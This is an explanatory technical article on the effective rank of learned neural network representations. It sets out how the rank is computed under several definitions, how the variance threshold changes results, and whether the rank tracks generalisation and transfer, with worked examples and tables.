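# Effective rank of learned representations: how it is measured and whether it tracks generalisation and transfer

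## What does it mean for a representation to have a rank?

The effective rank of a learned representation is an estimate of how many independent directions a neural network's internal activity uses across a set of inputs. The network maps an input, such as a photograph, to an output, such as the name of the object in it, through a sequence of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list it produces is the input's representation at that layer. Researchers measure effective rank in the hope of predicting, with little computation, how the network will perform on new inputs (generalisation) and how useful its representations will be for other tasks (transfer). Some take a low rank as a sign that training has found simple structure in the data, while others take it as a sign that training has destroyed information.

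### From inputs to a feature matrix

A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, enters a network as a vector (an ordered list) of 3,072 numbers. In the simplest kind of network, a layer multiplies the vector that it receives by a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It then applies a fixed non-linear function to each entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, write the step as

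$h^{(l)} = \sigma(W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)})$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the input, $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights of layer $l$ and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. The vector $h^{(l)}$ is the representation at layer $l$, and its entries are the features. A network with fifty layers therefore has fifty representations of the same photograph, often of different lengths.

Which layer to examine depends on the question. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024), a study of reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by labelled examples), uses the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023), a study of how one training method alters features, mostly uses the output of a block of layers partway through the network. One reason to look earlier in the network is neural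 collapse, the tendency of last-layer features to shrink to one point per class late in training.

Rank is a property of a collection of vectors, so it cannot be measured from the representation of a single input. The usual procedure is to pass n inputs through the network, record the d features of each at the chosen layer, and stack the results into an n × d feature matrix, with one row per input and one column per feature. This matrix depends on the choice of inputs as well as on the network. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* that a purely linear network has a rank of its own, because its layers multiply together into a single matrix, but a non-linear network does not. For non-linear networks they use the features of the penultimate layer.

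### A flat cloud of points

Each row of the feature matrix can also be read as the coordinates of a point, so n inputs give a cloud of n points in d-dimensional space. For example, suppose that d = 3 and 1,001 points are scattered through a large sheet of cardboard hanging at a tilt in a room. Each point has three coordinates (its distances from two walls and from the floor), and because of the tilt, all three vary a good deal from point to point. But the points differ almost entirely along the sheet's length and width, and very little through its thickness.

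Principal component analysis makes this precise. Variance along a direction is the average squared distance of the points from their mean, measured in that direction. The first principal component is the direction with the greatest variance, and each later component is the direction with the greatest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. Suppose the cardboard's variances along its three components are 9, 4 and 0.01. The first component then accounts for 69% of the total, the second for 31%, and the third, which is the thickness, for less than 0.1%. Two components describe the cloud almost perfectly, although no two of the original coordinates would.

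Singular values measure the same spreads on another scale. After each column's mean is subtracted from it, the square of each singular value of the matrix equals n − 1 times the variance along one principal component. Here the singular values are about 94.9, 63.2 and 3.2. In any number of dimensions, a few large singular values followed by many small ones indicate a flat cloud. ViT-B/16, a widely used image classifier, represents an image by 768 numbers at each of its blocks. When Andriushchenko and colleagues passed 12,800 ImageNet photographs through a standard version of it, 412 principal components were enough to account for 99% of the variance halfway through the network.

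Linear algebra already has an exact notion of rank, namely the number of singular values that differ from zero. For feature matrices it is nearly useless. The exact rank of the cardboard cloud is 3, and it stays 3 if the sheet becomes a thousand times thinner, since only a thickness of precisely zero would bring it down to 2. Real features almost always have some thickness in every direction. Photographs differ in lighting, background and countless small details, each of which leaves a trace, and the computer rounds every number it stores. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, warn that round-off error alone could change the count dramatically. Given enough inputs, almost every feature matrix therefore comes out at or near full rank, and a number that is the same for nearly every network cannot help to compare them. (The main exceptions are networks with "dead" units, which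 output zero for every input and so leave empty columns in the matrix.)

Effective rank relaxes the exact count to the number of directions that carry an appreciable share of the spread. *Deep Tabular Representation Corrector* (2026) gives the example of two strongly correlated quantities. Their points fall close to a line in the plane, so the exact rank is 2 while the effective rank is only slightly above 1. Many authors, including Huh and colleagues and Garrido and colleagues, compute effective rank from the Shannon entropy of the singular values, which is highest when the spread is equal in all directions. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead count the principal components needed to account for 99% of the variance, as do Moalla and colleagues. Both groups call this count the feature rank, though Andriushchenko and colleagues note that it is not the matrix rank in the strict sense.

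### Generalisation and transfer

A network generalises well if it is accurate on unseen inputs from the task it was trained on. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the loss (a measure of error) on the training examples from the expected loss over the distribution they come from. Large networks can memorise their training data, so a low training loss does not guarantee a low expected loss.

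Their remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), minimises the training loss across a neighbourhood of the weights, whereas ordinary training minimises it only at the weights themselves. At each step SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most steeply, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The radius rho is the length of this move, so rho = 0 gives ordinary training and a larger rho favours weights with a low loss over a wider neighbourhood.

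Transfer is how well a network's features work on a different dataset, usually one with different classes. To measure it, the experimenter freezes the network, collects its features on the new dataset and tests them there. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs collected by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, are convenient for testing both generalisation and transfer. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They are divided evenly into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images of the same size, but has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. These classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five, such as "trees", which contains maple, oak, palm,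 pine and willow.

Transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 is demanding because the classes differ. CIFAR-10 has no trees, so training on it does not directly reward features that separate a maple from an oak. The vehicle classes differ too, since CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 excludes them from both "automobile" and "truck". Transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 goes from many fine distinctions to a few coarse ones and is presumably easier.

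There are two standard ways to score frozen features. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the frozen features and the labels of the new dataset. It computes one weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the largest sum, which works when flat boundaries separate the classes. k-NN (k nearest neighbours) evaluation needs no training. It finds the k labelled examples whose feature vectors are closest to that of the test input and classifies the input by a vote among them. Andriushchenko and colleagues use k = 10 and classify CIFAR-10 images with features from networks trained on CIFAR-100, and vice versa. Garrido and colleagues try 36 settings of the procedure and report the best.

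Garrido and colleagues observe that a k-NN classifier depends on distances between points, while a linear probe depends on whether a flat boundary can separate the classes. Suppose the points near one face of the cardboard belong to class A and those near the other face to class B. A linear probe can separate the classes with a boundary inside the sheet, parallel to its faces. A k-NN classifier will do poorly, because a point's nearest neighbours often lie near the opposite face. The 99% count gives the cloud a rank of 2 and ignores the thickness, which is the only direction that matters for these labels.

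Both scores require labels for the dataset in question, which is an obstacle in self-supervised learning, where a network trains on unlabelled data. A common approach is to train the network to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same image. Garrido and colleagues note that the training loss of these methods is a poor guide to the quality of the features, and that there is no reconstructed image to inspect either. In practice, developers choose their settings by running linear probes on labelled data, which removes much of the benefit of self-supervised learning in fields where labels are scarce.

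Effective rank can be computed from the feature matrix alone, without training a classifier. It can be measured on fairly few inputs. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) uses samples of 2,000 images. It also takes little enough computation to measure repeatedly, and Gowda and Mittal record it for every layer at intervals throughout training to detect networks whose representations collapse. If effective rank tracked performance reliably, and one knew whether to prefer a high or a low value, one could use it to choose between networks or stop a failing run without labelling anything.

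### Two opposed expectations

Huh and colleagues' case for low rank begins with the claim that most natural data, including images, lies on a low-dimensional surface within the space of possible inputs, and that a task such as classification requires far fewer quantities than the input contains. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 3,072 numbers, and its label picks one of ten classes. They suggest that a network that memorises every training example without finding common structure will generally have a higher rank on test data than one with a parsimonious representation. On this view, a low rank on held-out inputs indicates that the features contain little variation beyond what the task requires.

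Several recent works share this outlook. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) judges a representation partly by how efficiently it encodes the information that later tasks need, and looks for transformations that reveal the data's low-dimensional structure in compact form. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tracks a version of effective rank that also accounts for the size of the weights. This quantity falls sharply during training after a short initial phase, more so in larger networks, and the paper treats this compression as part of the explanation for why large networks generalise. *Deep Tabular Representation Corrector* finds that networks for tabular data often do worse when effective rank is high, so it lowers the rank after training.

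Most of the case against low rank comes from self-supervised learning. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) distinguishes two failures. In complete collapse, the network maps every input to the same point. In dimensional collapse, the points remain distinct but fill only a lower-dimensional part of the space. The paper examined SimCLR, which pulls together the vectors of related images and pushes apart those of unrelated ones. SimCLR avoids complete collapse, but some singular values of its 128-dimensional output had fallen to zero. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes the same condition as redundancy between dimensions and cites several studies that link it to performance.

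Garrido and colleagues add a theoretical reason for wanting a high rank. They interpret a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover as implying that a linear classifier fits its training data better when its input has a higher rank. More directions give the classifier more ways to draw a boundary. If training presses the cardboard sheet perfectly flat, classes A and B merge, and no later classifier can separate them. Some authors therefore treat a high rank as a goal in itself. *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data* (2026) reports an effective rank of 86.4 for its own method and 38.2 for ordinary supervised training, and treats the lower rank as a defect.

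There is little dispute that extreme rank collapse is harmful. Moalla and colleagues found game-playing agents whose penultimate-layer units had all become inactive, so they chose actions with the same near-uniform probabilities in every situation. Gowda and Mittal trained 4,084 networks on small synthetic regression problems, and only 0.90% of the runs that stayed at a rank of about one reached a training loss below 0.001. Among runs whose rank stayed low without collapsing to one direction, 41% reached this loss, compared with 35% of runs whose rank stayed high throughout. That order reversed after the analysis adjusted for architecture, optimiser and other settings. These figures measure fit to the training data, not generalisation.

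The disagreement is therefore about intermediate ranks, and it depends on what the missing directions contained. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) compares dimensional collapse with a desirable kind of loss, in which deep layers drop low-level detail and keep what distinguishes classes. Both reduce the number of directions in use. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) cautions that effective rank does not directly measure task-relevant information. For example, ignoring leaf shape may not hurt a network trained for CIFAR-10, but it would make the tree classes of CIFAR-100 harder to tell apart.

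## How is effective rank computed, and how do the definitions differ?

Effective rank has at least eight definitions, all computed from the singular values of the feature matrix. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to the small singular values. The example below has an effective rank of 1.7 under one definition and 6 under another.

### The threshold rank

The threshold rank extends the 99% component count of the previous section to any chosen share of the variance. The computation has six steps:

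1. Collect the n × d feature matrix.
2. Centre the matrix by subtracting each column's mean from that column.
3. Compute the singular values and sort them from largest to smallest, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_m$, where m is the smaller of n and d.
4. Square them.
5. Add up the squares, starting with the largest, and divide each running total by the sum of all the squares.
6. Stop at the first running total that reaches 99%. The number of squares in it is the threshold rank.

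With $\tau$ for the chosen share, the formula is

$r_\tau = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i^2} \ge \tau\right\}$

The squares can stand in for the variances because the factor of n − 1 between them cancels.

Suppose a layer has six features, and its outputs on 10,000 inputs have variances of 58, 25, 11, 5.2, 0.5 and 0.3 along their principal components. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, the 6 × 6 table of how the features vary together. They add up to 100, so each is also a percentage of the total. The running totals are 58, 83, 94, 99.2, 99.7 and 100, so the threshold rank is 3 at 90%, 4 at both 95% and 99%, and 6 at 99.9%.

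The threshold rank at 99% is also the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that reproduces the centred features with a squared error of at most 1%. This follows from a standard theorem of linear algebra. If every point is replaced by the nearest point in a k-dimensional subspace, the subspace spanned by the first k components gives the smallest total squared error, which equals the sum of the discarded squares. An error of 1% in squared distance can be 10% in distance. In the example, four components leave out a variance of 0.8, so the typical error is about 0.9, while the typical distance of a point from the mean is 10.

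Andriushchenko and colleagues prefer this count to a fixed cut-off on the singular values because a suitable cut-off is often hard to find. Singular values grow with the number of inputs and the scale of the features, so a cut-off that suits one network may be useless for another. A percentage of the variance avoids this problem and is easy to interpret, but the percentage still has to be chosen. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026), which applies the same count to simulated networks of interacting units, calls any threshold arbitrary and also reports two threshold-free measures.

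Omitting centring is easy to do and can change the result completely. The singular values of an uncentred matrix measure distance from the origin, so the mean of the cloud counts as variation. Suppose that the mean vector in the example is ten times as long as the typical distance of the points from the mean. Its squared length is then 10,000, against a total variance of 100. The first singular direction accounts for at least 10,000/10,100, or 99.01%, of the total, so the threshold rank at 99% is 1 whatever the shape of the cloud. ReLU features are prone to this because they are never negative, so their means are usually well above zero. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how alike the answers of language models are, centres its vectors and reports that the mean direction otherwise dominates the spectrum. But Moalla and colleagues write their formula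 for the feature matrix itself, with no centring step, as do Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers*, a study of image classifiers.

### Measures without a threshold

The entropy rank, which Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli proposed in 2007, is the measure that Huh and colleagues and Garrido and colleagues use. It first converts the singular values into shares of their sum and then takes the exponential of the Shannon entropy of those shares:

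$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$

If k shares are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is ln k and its exponential is k. For unequal shares, the result is the number of equally strong directions that would have the same entropy. In the example, the shares are 39%, 26%, 17%, 12%, 3.6% and 2.8%, and the entropy rank is 4.4. Implementations usually guard against rounding error. *Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026), a study of walking robots, discards singular values below a tiny constant and adds the same constant inside the logarithm.

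*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) attributes a slightly different definition to Roy and Vetterli, using the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix instead of the singular values of the feature matrix. In the example, this gives 3.0 instead of 4.4. The formula is the same but is applied to a different matrix, because the singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues. An entropy rank is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies whether it was computed from the features or from their covariance.

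The participation ratio uses squares instead of logarithms. With $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, it is

$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$

In the example, the participation ratio is 10,000 divided by 4,137, or 2.4. Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, traces the measure to condensed matter physics in 1970 and notes that neuroscientists use it as the dimension of a neural representation. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a "softer" lower bound on the exact rank. Six equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 6. If one of them halves, the ratio falls to 5.8, and it reaches 5 only when that eigenvalue reaches zero. For the same eigenvalues, the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy rank.

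A third threshold-free measure is the stable rank, which *MLoRA* (2026) defines as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them:

$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$

Here it is 100/58, or 1.7. It depends only on the first direction's share of the total variance, not on how the remaining variance is divided.

These measures belong to one family. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) derives effective ranks from Hill's effective number, which has an adjustable order s. Applied to the eigenvalue shares $q_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, it is

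$N_s = \left(\sum_i q_i^s\right)^{1/(1-s)}$

Order s = 0 gives the exact rank, which is 6 in the example. As s approaches 1, the formula approaches the entropy rank on eigenvalues (3.0). Setting s = 2 gives the participation ratio (2.4), and as s approaches infinity, the formula approaches the stable rank (1.7). A lower order gives more weight to small eigenvalues. If all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal, every order gives the exact rank, so the measures differ only when the spectrum is uneven, as it nearly always is in trained networks.

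The weight a definition gives to small values affects the result. Suppose the two smallest directions in the example, which hold 0.8% of the variance, become flat. The participation ratio falls by less than 2%. The entropy rank falls by 4% when computed on eigenvalues and by 18%, from 4.4 to 3.6, when computed on singular values. The drop is larger on singular values because they are the square roots of the eigenvalues, so the two directions hold 6.4% of the sum of the singular values. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* warns that the entropy rank and the participation ratio can differ in size when the spectrum has a heavy tail, though they often agree on which of two clouds is more spread out.

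### Other counts and cut-offs

Reinforcement learning has its own variant of the threshold rank. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accumulate the singular values themselves instead of their squares:

$\mathrm{srank}_\delta = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i} \ge 1-\delta\right\}$

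They set $\delta$ to 0.01, which looks like the usual 99% but is stricter, because the threshold rank squares the singular values and the srank does not. Squaring gives the largest values a greater share of the total, so the srank is never below the threshold rank for the same percentage. In the example, the first five singular values make up 97.2% of the sum, so the srank is 6, while the threshold rank is 4. Moalla and colleagues point out that the srank has no connection to variance or reconstruction error.

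All the measures so far depend only on the relative sizes of the singular values, so multiplying every feature by the same number does not change them. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a measure that does change. In Moalla and colleagues' notation, their feature rank is the number of singular values for which

$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n}} > \delta$

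For centred features, $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$ is almost exactly the standard deviation along direction i, so with $\delta$ = 0.01 the measure counts the directions whose standard deviation exceeds 0.01. Lyle and colleagues were studying a form of collapse in which the features shrink towards zero. A measure that divides the singular values by their total or by the largest one cannot detect this, because their relative sizes may stay the same as the features shrink.

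PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, has a rank function of its own. Its default cut-off is meant to separate real directions from rounding error. In the form that Moalla and colleagues give, it counts the singular values for which

$\sigma_i > \epsilon \, n \, \sigma_1$

where $\epsilon$ is the precision of the stored numbers, about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ for the usual 32-bit format. The cut-off rises with the number of inputs. It is about 0.02% of the largest singular value for 2,000 inputs and 0.6% for 50,000. A user can instead fix it at a chosen fraction of $\sigma_1$, such as one thousandth, and the resulting count is a numerical rank. One thousandth of the largest singular value corresponds to one millionth of the largest variance, so this count usually stays close to the exact rank.

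Finally, Kim and colleagues divide a threshold rank at 95% by its largest possible value:

$\rho_\tau = \frac{r_\tau}{\min(n, d)}$

They use this normalised rank to compare layers of different widths, such as a feature layer with 128 entries and an output layer with ten. For two of their CIFAR-10 networks, the normalised ranks of the 128 features were 0.375 and 0.383, which correspond to 48 and 49 directions. The normalisation assumes that a wider layer ought to use proportionally more directions, which is doubtful where the task determines the rank. If two networks each use nine directions to separate ten classes, the normalised rank is 0.07 for the one with 128 features and 0.02 for the one with 512.

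The table gives every measure for the example unchanged, then with the two smallest directions set to zero, and then with every feature divided by 1,000.

| Measure | Example | Two smallest directions flattened | Features divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Threshold rank (99%) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Normalised threshold rank (95%) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Entropy rank, singular values | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
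| Entropy rank, eigenvalues | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Participation ratio | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Stable rank | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| srank (1%) | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Absolute count (cut-off 0.01) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| PyTorch default | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Numerical rank (one thousandth) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

### How far the measures agree

If the measures rose and fell together during training, the choice between them would matter less. Moalla and colleagues tested this on reinforcement learning agents that played Atari games or controlled simulated robots in MuJoCo. They recorded five measures throughout each training run: the entropy rank, the threshold rank at 99%, the srank, the absolute count of Lyle and colleagues, and the PyTorch default. They computed the correlation between every pair of measures within each run, then averaged the correlations over the runs.

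They report average correlations between 0.51 and 0.99, and the definitions form two clusters. The entropy rank and the threshold rank, which they call relative measures, agree closely with each other. The absolute count and the PyTorch default, which they call absolute measures, also agree closely with each other. The srank is closer to one cluster or the other depending on the environment and the type of unit. However, their heatmaps include an average below the reported range, 0.38 between the entropy rank and the absolute count for robot controllers with ReLU units.

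The next table gives some of their figures for Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of moments in training that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The lowest value in any single run is in brackets.

| Pair of measures | Atari | MuJoCo, tanh units | MuJoCo, ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rank and threshold rank | 0.94 (0.84) | 0.93 (0.87) | 0.78 (0.31) |
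| Absolute count and PyTorch default | 0.92 (0.55) | 0.78 (0.13) | 0.73 (0.13) |
| Threshold rank and PyTorch default | 0.68 (0.08) | 0.51 (0.02) | 0.48 (−0.60) |

A tau of 0.94 means that the two measures put about 97% of the pairs in the same order. A tau of −0.60 means that they put about 80% in opposite orders, so in at least one run the threshold rank mostly fell while the PyTorch count rose, or the reverse. The entropy rank and the threshold rank seem fairly interchangeable for following a single network, at least in the Atari and tanh runs, but replacing a relative measure with an absolute one is riskier.

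The labels "relative" and "absolute" do not fully explain the clusters. The PyTorch default also divides by the largest singular value, so rescaling the features does not change it. It probably resembles the absolute count because both use a very low cut-off, which lets a direction with a tiny share of the variance count as much as the largest one. The evidence also covers only changes over time within one run, so it does not establish that two measures would put different networks in the same order, which a researcher choosing between networks needs to know.

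### Flat subspaces and curved surfaces

All these measures describe the flat subspace that a cloud of points occupies, but the points may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on that surface. If the cardboard sheet from the previous section is rolled into a scroll, its points spread appreciably in three directions, so its linear rank is 3. Its intrinsic dimension is still 2, because two numbers are enough to fix a position on the sheet.

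The gap between effective rank and intrinsic dimension can be much larger. Suppose a network receives a single angle t, spread evenly around the circle, and produces 100 features: cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, and so on up to cos 50t and sin 50t. Every feature has a variance of one half and no two are correlated, so the participation ratio and the entropy rank are both 100, and the threshold rank at 99% is 99. Yet the points lie on a closed curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

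Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024), in *Learning to Compress*, propose a measure that is closer to intrinsic dimension. They use the Jacobian, the matrix of the rates at which each feature changes when each entry of the input changes slightly. Its rank at a given input is the number of independent directions in which the features can move from that point. Their "local rank" is the average of this number over the data:

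$\mathrm{LR}_l = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{rank}(J_x p_l)\right]$

where $p_l$ maps an input to the values at layer l before the non-linear function, and $J_x p_l$ is its Jacobian at x. In practice they count the singular values of the Jacobian above a small cut-off, for the same reason that nobody uses the exact rank of a feature matrix. In the example with the angle, the local rank is 1. They trained a three-layer network on synthetic data and a four-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and in both the local rank fell in every layer towards the end of training.

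The local rank can also overstate the dimension of the surface. The Jacobian covers every possible change to the input, including changes that turn a digit into visual noise, while real images vary in far fewer ways.

Linear rank and intrinsic dimension measure different things, and neither is a better version of the other. A linear classifier can use each of the 100 features of the angle separately. For instance, it can separate inputs where cos 50t is positive from those where it is negative, which no linear boundary could do given only cos t and sin t. The high linear rank therefore reflects dimensions that a linear probe can use, even though a single number generates all the features. But a high linear rank is not evidence that a network has retained many independent facts about its input.

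### One name for several quantities

Papers use "effective rank" to mean different things. Kumar and colleagues use it for the srank, Kim and colleagues for a threshold rank at 95%, Balduzzi for the participation ratio, and Tommaselli and colleagues for the entropy rank. For the six-feature example, these four definitions give 6, 4, 2.4 and 4.4. Papers sometimes cite a source that defines effective rank differently from how they use it. Kim and colleagues, for example, credit their threshold rank to Roy and Vetterli, whose measure is the entropy rank.

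Other names are ambiguous too. Andriushchenko and colleagues use "feature rank" for the 99% count, Lyle and colleagues for the absolute count, and Tommaselli and colleagues for the entropy rank of the features. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) writes "srank" for the stable rank and notes that the stable rank is also called "numerical rank".

Studies also differ in which matrix they measure. Balduzzi, in work on consciousness, measures the effective rank of Jacobians rather than features. Tommaselli and colleagues apply the entropy rank to features, weights and Jacobians, and compare plain networks for controlling the four-legged robot Spot with networks that add normalisation and shortcut connections. With these additions, the effective rank of the features was about 22 higher, but the effective ranks of the Jacobians, averaged over all phases of the robot's walk, were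 almost identical, at 9.85 for the plain networks and 9.77 for the others.

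## How much does the answer depend on the variance threshold?

Studies use different variance thresholds. Andriushchenko and colleagues and Moalla and colleagues count the components needed to reach 99% of the variance, and Kim and colleagues use 95%. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a study of small networks of the kind used for language, also reports the count at 95%. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, use 90% for networks that classify tabular data. The threshold rank never falls as the threshold rises, and it often grows severalfold, so ranks at different thresholds are not comparable. Whether the threshold also changes which of two networks has the higher rank matters more in practice, because most uses of effective rank compare networks.

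### How far the number moves

The growth depends on how quickly the variances shrink from one principal component to the next. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, examined three families of image networks and found that the covariance eigenvalues of intermediate layers often follow a power law:

$\lambda_j \propto j^{-\alpha}$

The tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first when $\alpha$ = 1, and a hundredth when $\alpha$ = 2. Ghosh and colleagues propose $\alpha$ as a measure of a network's quality, but the law also makes it easy to see how the choice of threshold affects the rank. The table gives the threshold rank of a layer with 1,000 features whose variances follow the law exactly.

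| Exponent $\alpha$ | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 473 | 688 | 928 | 993 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 110 | 508 | 924 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 57 | 378 |

With $\alpha$ = 1.5, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% multiplies the rank by almost 13. With $\alpha$ = 1, the rank only doubles, because reaching 90% already takes nearly half of the 1,000 features. With $\alpha$ = 2, six components reach 90%, but going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 321.

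The three layers come in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary widely. The layer with $\alpha$ = 1 has 79 times the rank of the layer with $\alpha$ = 2 at the 90% threshold, 16 times at 99% and 2.6 times at 99.9%. A finding that a training method halves the rank therefore applies only to the threshold used, even if the rank falls at every threshold.

The dependence can be much stronger in theory. *Covariance spectra of random linear systems near instability* (2026) derives the spectrum of a class of random systems, which are not neural networks, in the limit of infinite size. Far along that spectrum, the unexplained share of variance is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of components, so raising the threshold from 90% to 99% would take about a thousand times as many components.

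### When the ordering can change

A network's cumulative-variance curve plots, for each k, the share of the variance that the first k components hold. The threshold rank is calculated from these shares.

If network A's curve is at or above network B's at every k, A's rank cannot exceed B's at any threshold, because A's curve reaches each threshold no later than B's. If the curves cross, some threshold gives A the lower rank and another gives B the lower rank.

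Which of two models has the higher effective rank can depend on the variance threshold. For example, this happens if model A has one component with 90.4% of the variance and twelve with 0.8% each, while model B has four components with 25% each.

| Threshold | Rank of model A | Rank of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 4 |
| 92.5% | 4 | 4 |
| 95% | 7 | 4 |
| 99% | 12 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 13 | 4 |

At a 90% threshold, A looks nearly collapsed and B has four times its rank, but at 99%, A has three times the rank of B. Both results are correct, because A has one dominant direction and many low-variance ones, and the threshold determines whether the low-variance ones count.

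A threshold-free measure does not remove the problem. The participation ratio (1.2 for A, 4 for B) and the entropy rank on eigenvalues (1.7 for A, 4 for B) both put A below B, as the 90% count does. The entropy rank on singular values (7.5 for A, 4 for B) puts A above B, as the 99% count does. The weight each measure gives to small components has the same effect as a threshold. If the curves did not cross, the exact rank, the entropy rank on eigenvalues, the participation ratio and the stable rank would all be consistent with the threshold ranks.

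Spectra like that of model A occur in real networks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the share of centred variance in the first two components at each layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, over 65,705 activations from 88 articles. After layer 3, the first component holds 92.7% and the second 0.81%. The threshold rank is therefore 1 at 90% and at least 9 at 99%, since none of the remaining components can hold more than 0.81%.

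In untrained versions of the same network, the largest component at layer 3 holds less than 5% of the variance, so the rank at 90% is at least 19. Training reduces it to 1. Data on two components are not enough to tell whether the reduction also holds at 99%, because that depends on how the trained network divides the last 6.5% of its variance.

### Published tests of the threshold

The most direct test is in the study of sharpness-aware minimisation by Andriushchenko and colleagues. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) with a range of values of the radius rho, and computed the rank at variance thresholds of 95%, 99% and 99.9%. The ranks changed with the threshold, but the trend and the ordering of the networks by rho did not.

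This is good evidence that the relation between rho and rank in these networks does not depend on the choice of 99%, but weaker evidence about effective rank in general. All the networks share one architecture, and within each comparison they differ in one setting, which the experimenters increased in steps. Such networks probably have spectra of similar shape, so their curves are unlikely to cross. Networks that differ in architecture, training loss or data could easily have spectra of different shapes. The test also omits thresholds below 95%, and the paper reports ranks for vision transformers only at 99%.

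The same paper departs from 99% in one experiment, which uses a two-layer network with 100 hidden units trained on 20 examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues raised the threshold to 99.99%, they explain, to obtain a smooth trend and a clear separation between the values of rho. At this threshold, the rank was 19 with ordinary training, the maximum possible for 20 centred points, and 4 with sharpness-aware minimisation. They disclose this choice and the effect may well be real, but a threshold picked because it separates the curves cannot be used to test whether they separate. The main experiments do not have this weakness.

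Gong and colleagues tested lower thresholds and compared layers instead of networks. In TabPFN-3, a pretrained network with 24 layers, they found that the rank rises in the early layers and falls near the output. They repeated the measurement at four thresholds on datasets from a standard benchmark. The table shows the highest rank at any layer divided by the rank at the first layer and by the rank at the last layer, with each ratio averaged over datasets.

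| Threshold | Highest rank ÷ first layer | Highest rank ÷ last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.41 | 2.80 |
| 85% | 2.40 | 2.57 |
| 90% | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| 95% | 2.54 | 1.84 |

Effective rank rises and then falls across the layers at every threshold tested. The size of the rise hardly changes, but the fall near the output shrinks steadily as the threshold increases. The last layer has a little over a third of the highest rank at 80% and more than half at 95%, probably because it puts most of its variance into a few strong directions but keeps many weak ones. Gong and colleagues did not test 99%, where the fall might be smaller still.

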